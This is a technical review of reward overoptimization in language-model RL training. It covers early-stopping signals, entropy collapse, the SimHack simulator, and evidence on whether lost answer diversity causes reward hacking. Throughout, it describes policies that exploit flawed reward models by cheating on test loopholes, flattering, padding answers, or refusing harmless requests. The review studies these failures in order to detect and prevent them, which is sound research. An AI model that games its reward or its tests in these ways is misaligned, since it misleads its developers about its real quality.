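In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) draws on his own runs, which used one or a few GPUs and rewards computed by programs. His troubleshooting guide treats "reward up, eval down" and entropy that collapses and then explodes as different symptoms. He advises checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour for the first, and checking entropy, the spread of rewards and the length of answers for the second. In one of his runs, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and in another, a search agent's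 entropy collapsed at step 30. One person's runs on small models can't establish how often the two failures coincide, but they suggest that developers should log both signals.

### Stopping on outliers in the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a stopping rule for preference training that uses a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM represents each answer with 128 or 256 numbers, and its training penalizes information in those numbers that does not help predict people's preferences.

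To find outliers, the researchers first compute the average and spread of these numbers over the reference model's answers. For each answer from the trained policy, they then compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the answer lies from that average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the reference answers vary little. If the reference answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a reference answer would lie at least as far out. An answer counts as an outlier if this probability is below a cutoff such as 1%. The signal, which they call MOP, is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

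GPT-4 was asked to label an answer as an exploit if it was badly repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. In tests with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets, these exploits consistently appeared as outliers, while ordinary answers from the trained policies stayed close to the reference answers. MOP was low early in training and later rose sharply, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

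Miao and colleagues then used MOP to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers on two prompt sets, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. Early stopping gave a substantially higher win rate than training without any control, and a higher one than training with a KL penalty. The researchers had tuned the KL coefficient by hand over eight values from 0.0001 to 1.

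The comparison still favours early stopping because it leaves out Anthropic-Harmless, the prompts on which the KL penalty appears to have worked best. In a separate test, a policy trained on InfoRM won 64.4% of comparisons against the KL-penalized policy on Anthropic-Helpful but only 34.9% on Anthropic-Harmless. The early-stopping experiment also has no run that stopped at a fixed KL or at the checkpoint with the best win rate, and its description does not state the MOP level that triggered the stop. The experiment shows that stopping early beat training to the end, but not that a developer needs MOP to decide when to stop.

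MOP is closer to a KL budget, with distance measured only in features that help predict preferences. It does not measure diversity. It would be near zero for a policy that always gave the same ordinary answer to each prompt, and high for one that gave many different strange answers.

According to Miao and colleagues, the signal works only with InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation do not reliably correspond to exploits. A developer who wants to use the signal must therefore train an InfoRM model, and may then prefer to use it as the reward. On Anthropic-Helpful, the policy trained on InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. However, a policy trained on InfoRM could learn to exploit the same model that is supposed to detect exploits, which is one reason to keep InfoRM as a separate monitor.

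### Rolling back when entropy falls and reward stalls

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined an entropy signal with a reward signal. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and web pages, using up to 75 rounds of search and other tools per question. A second language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct answer.

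Let H̄ be entropy and ā the judge's score, both averaged over a window of w updates. The rule triggers at update u if

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

for P checks in a row. In words, entropy has dropped by at least δ_H while the score has changed by no more than δ_a. The score in this rule leaves out the bonuses and penalties that the training reward adds for behaviour such as repeated searches, so changes in those cannot hide a plateau. The description leaves w, P, δ_H and δ_a without values, so another developer would have to choose all four.

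When the rule triggers, training returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restoring the policy and the optimizer state. It then resumes with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, down from 2 × 10⁻⁶ at the start. Tang and colleagues chose not to use a strong bonus throughout because, in their view, early training already explores enough and extra entropy could interfere with learning from the first successes.

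In their main run, they restarted training from step 20 and ran it to step 25. Entropy recovered, the policy drifted from the reference model more slowly, and its validation score ended higher than in the original continuation. But this was a single run, and the restart changed both the bonus and the learning rate. A restart with unchanged settings might also have done better by chance. A restart with only the lower learning rate would have shown whether the change in the bonus mattered.

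The rule is sensible for detecting stalled exploration, because requiring a plateau in reward prevents an alarm when entropy falls because accuracy is rising. It would detect overoptimization poorly, since the proxy reward is still rising at that point and the rule would not trigger. The judge in this experiment had the correct answers, so its score was probably close to gold reward. With an ordinary learned reward, a developer would need to look for the plateau in an independent measure of quality.

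### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karwowski and colleagues, derives a stopping rule that doesn't use entropy or diversity. The rule assumes a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, and a known upper limit on the angle between the proxy and gold rewards.

In the simple case of one prompt with finitely many answers, the proxy reward can be written as a vector r whose coordinates are the answers' scores minus the average score over all answers. The gold reward can be written the same way, and θ is the largest possible angle between the two vectors. The change a training step makes to the answers' probabilities is also a vector. If the angle between this vector and r is φ, the step raises the average proxy reward by the length of the step times the length of r times cos φ.

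Some gold reward within the angle θ loses from that step only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ length of the step < sin θ × length of r

For example, let three answers A, B and C have proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let the policy start with equal probabilities. The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from C to A. When C has none left, A is at two thirds and B is at one third. The only way to raise the proxy reward further is then to move probability from B to A, which raises it half as much for the same amount of probability moved.

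The cosine of θ is the lowest correlation the two rewards may have when every possible answer counts equally. If the developer knows the correlation is at least 0.8, sin θ is at most 0.6. Since 0.5 is less than 0.6, training stops when the probability of C reaches zero. Suppose the gold rewards are 1, 1.1 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.82 with the proxy. By the time training stops, the average gold reward has risen from 0.70 to 1.03, and continuing would lower it to 1.00. Entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.64 nats while the policy is improving.

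The rule guarantees that no step before the stop lowers gold reward, whichever gold reward within the angle is the true one. However, it can stop too early. If the gold rewards were also 2, 1 and 0, it would stop at an average of 1.67 when 2 was available.

Developers can't apply the rule directly to a language model because they don't know θ, and because a correlation that counts every possible string equally depends almost entirely on nonsense that the policy never writes. Still, the theorem suggests tracking something that entropy does not measure, which is how far the policy has to move for each further gain in proxy reward. Danger begins when that distance becomes large.

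### How much a stopping rule can gain

A rule that stops training or returns to an earlier checkpoint can do no better than the best checkpoint from that training run. In Clark and colleagues' DRaFT experiment, scaling down the trained weights beat every earlier checkpoint, which shows that better models can exist than any that training produces along the way.

Gao's gold-reward curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5 peaks at 7.4 nats of KL. Stopping at 4 nats keeps about 96% of the peak reward, and stopping at 25 nats keeps about 72%. Any stop between 3.6 and 13.1 nats keeps at least 95%, so a rough KL budget already works well on this curve.

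A smarter signal can help more when the peak moves from run to run. Suppose a developer always stops at 7.4 nats, but b varies because the reward models differ in quality:

| b | KL at the peak | Peak gold reward | Gold reward at 7.4 nats | Share of the peak kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 93% |

Even a perfect diversity alarm would improve on the fixed budget by only 7 to 9% of the peak here, so one that sometimes triggers much too late could easily do worse. The advantage could be larger for a developer who has no idea where the peak lies, or whose runs collapse more suddenly than this smooth curve.

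Rolling back and resuming with new settings, as in Long-MDR, avoids the limit because training takes a new path. Any gain beyond the old peak comes from the new settings, so the method should be tested like any other change to training. A fair comparison would also count the computation used on the abandoned branch.

### Predicting exploitation before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run starts, when exploitation will begin. They study models that learn to solve programming problems and can cheat by using known loopholes in the tests. A program can detect this cheating. They define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions use a loophole.

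In their experiments, models that cheated more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point than models that cheated less. The onset also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of solutions sampled per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings. A fixed number of training steps is therefore an unreliable stopping rule.

SimHack is a small simulator that stores, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheating one and anything else. At each simulated step it samples solutions from these probabilities, then uses patterns learned from real runs to update the probabilities for those problems and related ones. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model.

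| Basis for the prediction | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups | Loss for the early-onset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |

SimHack predicted the typical onset of cheating better than five real runs of the same setup did. The last column, which shows the step by which the earliest fifth of runs reach onset, matters more for safety, and there SimHack improved the prediction only slightly. Onset as defined here also comes too late for a stopping rule, because a policy that cheats half the time is already unusable. A developer would need to predict when cheating reaches a much lower rate.

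The researchers also used the simulator to order the problems so that training ran 96.6% longer before the onset. By the standards used here, this is a delay, although they report that performance without cheating also improved.

SimHack requires a program that detects cheating. In preference training, the errors of a learned reward are often matters of degree, such as favoring responses that are slightly too long or too flattering, and no program can count them reliably.

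### Testing an alarm

The data behind SimHack would suit a test of diversity alarms. It covers 325 runs and records the sampled solutions, rewards and detected cheating at every step. A researcher could measure how diverse the solutions are and check whether diversity falls before cheating spreads, after it spreads, or in runs where it never does. The equivalent for preference training would be many runs with a gold reward model and proxy reward models of different quality.

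Such a test should count both false alarms, which stop a run while gold reward is still rising, and missed alarms, which let gold reward fall well below its peak. Reporting only the share of overoptimized runs that a rule detects would be misleading, because a rule that stopped every run after ten steps would detect them all. The test therefore needs to include healthy runs, especially those in which entropy falls because the policy is improving. The researcher should also choose the threshold and window on one set of runs and test them on another.

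The final measure of each stopping rule is the gold reward of the checkpoint it returns, as a share of the highest gold reward in the run. A fixed KL budget, chosen on the same earlier runs, is the natural baseline because training code usually measures KL anyway.

The other baseline is to measure gold reward periodically and keep the best checkpoint, as Ackermann and colleagues did with a language model as the judge. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Ten checkpoints require 5,000 judgements, which is a substantial cost with human judges but a modest one with a model. Picking the highest of ten noisy scores also exaggerates the chosen checkpoint's quality, so its final score should come from new prompts. A diversity alarm is worth having only if it leads to a checkpoint nearly as good for much less money, or if it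 shows when to pay for the next round of judgements.

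## Whether lost diversity causes overoptimization or only accompanies it

Early stopping triggered by a drop in diversity can work whenever diversity and gold reward fall at about the same time, whatever the reason. But protecting diversity improves answers only if its loss is part of what makes them worse, and diversity and gold reward could fall together without either causing the other.

### Three explanations

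One explanation is that losing diversity causes overoptimization. A reward model may be about right on average over many kinds of answer but wrong about particular ones. A policy that gives many kinds of answer averages over those errors, while a collapsed policy depends on the reward model being right about the few it still gives.

Another possibility is that strong optimization causes both lost diversity and overoptimization. Maximizing a score narrows the range of answers even when the score is correct, and it also pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

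The last possibility is that exploiting the reward model causes the loss of diversity. A flaw in a reward model often favours one pattern, such as a flattering opening or a fixed layout. A policy that has learned the pattern uses it in every answer, which makes the answers more alike.

Watching a single training run can't separate these explanations, because all of them predict that variety and gold reward fall together. They differ in what should happen when a researcher intervenes in a run that would otherwise overoptimize:

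| Intervention | Collapse as cause | Common cause | Exploitation as cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise variety, with KL and proxy reward unchanged | Gold reward rises | No change | No change |
| Correct the reward model and optimize as hard as before | Gold reward rises, variety stays low | Gold reward rises, variety stays low | Both rise |
| Optimize less | Both rise | Both rise | Both rise |

Most of the available evidence comes from experiments like those in the last row, which can't distinguish between the explanations. More than one explanation may be true. Raising variety could even lower gold reward if it adds bad answers that the proxy overrates.

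For collapse to cause overoptimization, the reward model's errors also have to favour bad answers. If 100 answers all have a gold reward of 1, and the proxy's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.25 points on average. A policy that always gives that answer will be overrated too, but its gold reward will still be 1. Gold reward falls only if the answers that survive the collapse are worse than the ones that disappear. In that case the policy is already exploiting a flaw in the reward model, and the question is whether keeping its answers varied would have limited the harm.

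### Collapse with nothing to exploit

Training can make a model's answers more alike even when the reward is exact and has no errors to exploit. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to write paths between two points in a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model wrote only one path per pair. They prove that once every wrong step has zero probability, further updates never make the choice among valid steps more even on average.

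Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs fell as variety disappeared. The loss of variety may have caused the drop, but training continued throughout, so overtraining could have caused both. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs. Q-learning, which trains the model's output scores to predict future reward, kept both variety and accuracy when given a reward or penalty at each step. A model can therefore be accurate without losing variety, even when the reward is exact.

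A policy can also collapse when it earns almost no reward. In another of Verma's runs, a model had to write multi-line code edits and almost never succeeded. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and it ended up writing four tokens per answer. Verma attributes the collapse to the combination of an all-or-nothing reward, a low success rate and a clipping rule that did nothing to counter falling entropy.

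A policy can also be narrow without being bad. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of five kinds of problem, each with several valid solutions. A program checks every answer and identifies which solution it uses. The researchers measure diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, so a policy can't raise its score just by being right more often.

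On 128 graph-colouring problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts, but 95.1% of pairs of correct answers gave the same colouring. Across the three easier levels of the benchmark, seven leading models were correct 99.1% of the time with an average diversity of 0.232. The most diverse model with under 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.570 and solved 27.3% of its prompts. The models differ in many ways besides diversity, but the comparison rules out a simple link between diversity and quality.

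The same paper's training runs on Python problems are more informative, because they share a model and a method. All five ordinary runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model ended with the policy repeating a single completion for each prompt. The paper gives separate final scores for two of these runs, with a pass@8 of 0.172 in one and 1.000 in the other. Both had collapsed equally, but the first repeated mostly wrong answers and the second repeated right ones.

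### Raising accuracy by lowering entropy

Several groups have lowered entropy on purpose and found that accuracy rose. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model only for low entropy and gave it no correct answers to learn from. They report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way performed as well as or better than it did when trained with GRPO and RLOO on 60,000 labelled examples.

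Token entropy can fall while a model's answers stay just as varied in meaning, so a method that reduces variety of meaning is a better test of whether lost diversity causes overoptimization. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* trains a model to lower its semantic entropy, which measures how evenly its answers are spread over different meanings. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.7% to 51.6%, again without labels.

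A model can become more accurate by losing diversity. Suppose that on 60% of questions, the right answer is the model's most common one, with a probability of 50%. On the other 40%, a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the right one has 30%. The model is then right 42% of the time. If it always gave its most common answer, it would be right 60% of the time, and its answer to each question would never vary.

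The same sharpening lowers the model's accuracy on the other 40% of questions from 30% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for training that rewards whichever answer is most common in a sample. The policy converges on its most probable answer, which the paper counts as reward hacking if the answer is wrong. With such a reward, collapse and exploitation are the same event, so neither causes the other.

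Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model trained on a reward based on its own token entropy. Its accuracy on programming problems peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and settled at 13.9% by step 160, while the entropy of its answers approached zero. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

Some of the gains from lowering entropy probably have little to do with diversity. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports its largest improvements for models that began near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. Learning to present an answer properly could account for much of that improvement. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier result that an entropy bonus with no outcome reward improved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's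 mathematics score by about 25%. If raising and lowering entropy both help, the direction may not matter. Contaminated training data is another possible explanation, though *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* still found gains in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data.

These results show that losing entropy doesn't always make answers worse. However, none of these methods trained a model against a learned preference reward, so entropy collapse could still be harmful in that setting.

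### Raising diversity and measuring correctness

d'Aliberti and colleagues also intervened in the opposite direction. They compared a KL penalty with a method they call replay, which stores one correct example of each distinct solution found during training and keeps training the model on all of them equally. The table shows two of their domains, algebra problems and planning a snack from a list of ingredients, for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The KL coefficient was 0.3, the strongest they tried. The pass@8 figures for ordinary training average only two runs.

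| Domain | Method | Diversity | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Ordinary training | 0.000 | 0.460 |
| Algebra | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |
| Snack planning | Ordinary training | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| Snack planning | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Snack planning | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |

In algebra, the KL penalty gave more diversity than replay but only about a quarter of replay's pass@8. In snack planning, it did better than replay on both measures. The penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, which already had a diversity of 0.91 in snack planning. The change in correctness cannot be an effect of diversity alone in either case, because the KL penalty restricts everything the policy learns and replay gives the policy extra practice on correct answers.

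A larger model showed how replay can help without adding variety. With 7 billion parameters, ordinary training on algebra raised pass@8 from 0.227 to 0.365, after which it fell to zero. With replay it ended at 0.744, but diversity was only 0.017. (This was one pair of runs.)

The experiment that came closest to changing diversity alone varied only how often replay used each stored solution. One version used all stored solutions equally, and the other used each in proportion to how often the policy had recently produced it. Equal use yielded 0.318 more distinct correct solutions per prompt in eight attempts than proportional use, averaged over the five domains. Pass@8 changed by +0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.119 to +0.139.

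The common-cause explanation predicts this result, but the interval is wide enough to include a benefit or a loss of more than ten points. Because a program checked the answers, the experiment also doesn't test whether diversity protects a policy from a flawed reward.

### Repairing the reward instead

Researchers can also make the reward harder to exploit and measure what happens to quality and variety. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five reward models that share a base and differ only in small sets of added weights. An extra term in training pushed these sets of weights apart. An answer on which the five models disagree is probably unlike the answers they were trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the average score.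 It also keeps a KL penalty.

They tested this on Reddit summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and, as in Gao's experiment, a larger gold model that had relabelled the preference data. Optimizing the plain average of the five scores still led to clear overoptimization. With the disagreement penalty, overoptimization disappeared across four random seeds, and the gold score was higher despite a lower proxy score. The method also reached higher gold scores at a smaller KL than ordinary training on a single reward model, so it did more than slow the policy down.

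"Diverse" in the paper's title describes the reward models. The researchers tracked gold score, proxy score, KL and disagreement, but not how varied the summaries were. Measuring variety could have separated the explanations. All of them predict that a better reward leads to better answers, but only the explanation that exploitation causes the loss of diversity predicts that the answers will also be more varied. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty lowered the proxy score by discouraging unfamiliar answers, both good and bad. If so, the summaries may have become less varied while they improved.

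GX-Chen and colleagues' 2026 test of ROSA is related but not a replication. ROSA beat several baselines, including a similar disagreement penalty. Because ROSA is designed to hedge across judges, this comparison favours variety, but ROSA also changes the objective.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether exploitation makes answers alike. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model's probabilities supply the training signal. The teacher's signal favoured correct answers in one setup, but in another, which used the model Qwen3-4B, it favoured long, repetitive and incorrect ones, and training collapsed. Training recovered when the researchers excluded those answers from the updates, and starting from a cleaner model prevented the collapse.

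Here, correcting the signal stopped the repetition, as we would expect if exploitation were the cause. But this was repetition within an answer. A policy could write many different answers that each repeat themselves, so the result doesn't show what happens to variety among the answers to a prompt.

### Are low-entropy policies exploited faster?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that lost diversity causes overoptimization. It argues that training a policy cautiously on a fixed dataset makes it less safe when it later trains against a reward model, contrary to what developers often assume. According to the paper, cautious training lowers the policy's entropy, its answers become less varied, and later training then finds the reward model's blind spots sooner.

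The researchers trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on general preference data, using a different β for each. They then trained each copy on grade-school mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and exact-answer accuracy as the gold reward. Their damage score adds up how much more the proxy reward grew than accuracy did over training.

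| β in DPO | Damage score | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rose with β, and the paper reports a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. But with three values, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The paper reports no repeated runs.

The theory behind the first step also contradicts itself. The paper's proposition is that entropy never rises as β rises, but the proof sketch and the longer proof in the appendix both derive the opposite, that entropy never falls as β rises. Both then present this result as confirming the proposition.

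The longer derivation also omits a term for the reference model. With that term restored, the slope of entropy with respect to β is

(1/β²) · [ Var(r)/β + Cov(r, log π_ref) ]

where the variance and covariance are over the policy's answers. The variance term is never negative. The covariance is negative when the reward favours answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and it can outweigh the variance. So entropy can move either way, as a prompt with two possible answers shows. Let the better answer score one point more than the other:

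| β | Entropy if the reference model is split 50–50 | Entropy if it gives the better answer 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1.000 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 2.379 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

There is no general answer to whether lost diversity causes overoptimization or only accompanies it, so it has to be measured. The three trained copies had almost identical entropies, between about 0.81 and 0.82. During the later training, the copy with the highest β gained a little entropy, while the one with the lowest β lost a little. An entropy difference of about 0.01 is unlikely to have caused a nearly fivefold difference in damage.

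The evidence also goes against the next step in the argument, that collapse led the policy to produce answers the reward models misjudge. If it had, the answers should have been further from the reward models' training data. The most cautious copy's answers were closer to it, at a distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the least cautious. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, and the paper attributes this to low diversity combined with the compressed range of answers, but it has no experiment that changes only diversity.

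The damage score has a problem of its own. Sahoo and colleagues divide both proxy reward and accuracy by their values at the start of training, then subtract the second ratio from the first. Only positive differences count as damage. For most of training the difference was negative, which means that accuracy had grown more than proxy reward relative to where each began. (The paper reads a negative difference as the proxy overestimating performance.)

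In the copy with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, which requires a starting value very close to zero. For example, if the policy got nothing right in the first batch and about 36% right later, the formula would divide by roughly 0.00000012 and produce a number of that size. A large real improvement would then count as zero damage. The reported results don't include each copy's accuracy over time, so it is unclear whether any of them became worse at mathematics.

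Finally, the penalty on drift in the second stage is proportional to the β from the first. The copy with the highest β therefore trained with a coefficient almost eight times that of the copy with the lowest, before an adjustment for how far the policy had moved. So the copies differed in more than their starting point, though this may not explain the result, since a stronger penalty would normally reduce exploitation. A cleaner test would change the entropy of the starting policy directly and use the same penalty for every copy.

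### What else changes with diversity

The learning rate is the most obvious confounder. When d'Aliberti and colleagues lowered it in ordinary training, pass@8 rose from 0.325 to 0.429 in graph colouring and from 0.531 to 0.600 in snack planning. Diversity also rose, from almost zero to 0.062 and 0.077. Quality and diversity would therefore be positively correlated across such runs even if diversity had no effect on quality.

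Answer length can create a similar pattern. If a 100-token answer averages 1 nat of entropy per token and the policy learns to add 100 tokens of predictable padding at 0.1 nats each, average token entropy falls to 0.55 nats, although the entropy of the whole answer rises from 100 to 110 nats. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the padding would also raise the proxy score, while readers would like the answers less. Entropy would seem to have collapsed just as overoptimization set in, even though what the answers propose would be as varied as before.

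Matching runs by their KL from the reference model removes some of these problems but introduces another. KL depends on both the policy's entropy and how probable its answers are under the reference model. If two policies have the same KL but one has 1 nat more entropy, its answers must be less probable under the reference model, by a factor of about 2.7 on a geometric average. Any difference in quality could come from the extra variety or from the less typical answers.

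The choice of judge can also reverse the result. If the proxy and the judge both overrate flattery, the judge's scores will show no drop in quality when the policy collapses onto flattering answers. A diversity bonus that reduced the flattery would then appear to make the answers worse.

### A decisive experiment

The missing experiment would vary diversity while holding KL and proxy reward fixed, then measure gold reward with an independent judge. It should vary diversity of meaning rather than entropy, because changing entropy at a fixed KL also changes how typical the answers are under the reference model.

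Part of this question can be tested without training a model. For each prompt, a researcher could sample 1,000 answers from the reference model, score them with the proxy and group them by meaning. The researcher would then select two sets of 50 answers with the same average proxy score and the same average length, one from as few groups as possible and the other from as many as possible. Choosing evenly among 50 of the 1,000 sampled answers gives either set a KL divergence from the reference model of about log(20), or 3 nats. If the varied set has the higher gold reward, variety helps at that KL divergence and proxy score.

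This would miss exploits that the reference model never writes, and it can't show how narrowing affects what the policy learns next. The second part would start several training runs from one checkpoint, taken before gold reward peaks. Some runs would reward variety of meaning and others would penalize it, with the coefficient adjusted to keep variety near a set level. The researcher would tune the KL penalty in each run and compare the runs at points where both KL and proxy reward match. The comparison should exclude any points where they can't both be matched.

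Another group of runs would optimize just as hard against a corrected reward model, trained on labelled examples of the exploits found so far. If diversity recovers in those runs without being rewarded, exploitation was making the answers alike. If diversity stays low while gold reward improves, optimization itself was reducing it.

Human judges would be best for the final scores. A gold model could do most of the scoring if it came from a different model family and was trained on different preference data. Humans would then judge a sample to check for biases it shares with the proxy. About 1,100 comparisons would be enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between one pair of policies. But more prompts can't replace more training runs. Even with five seeds in each of five domains, d'Aliberti and colleagues' replay comparison could not exclude an effect of 11 points in either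 direction.
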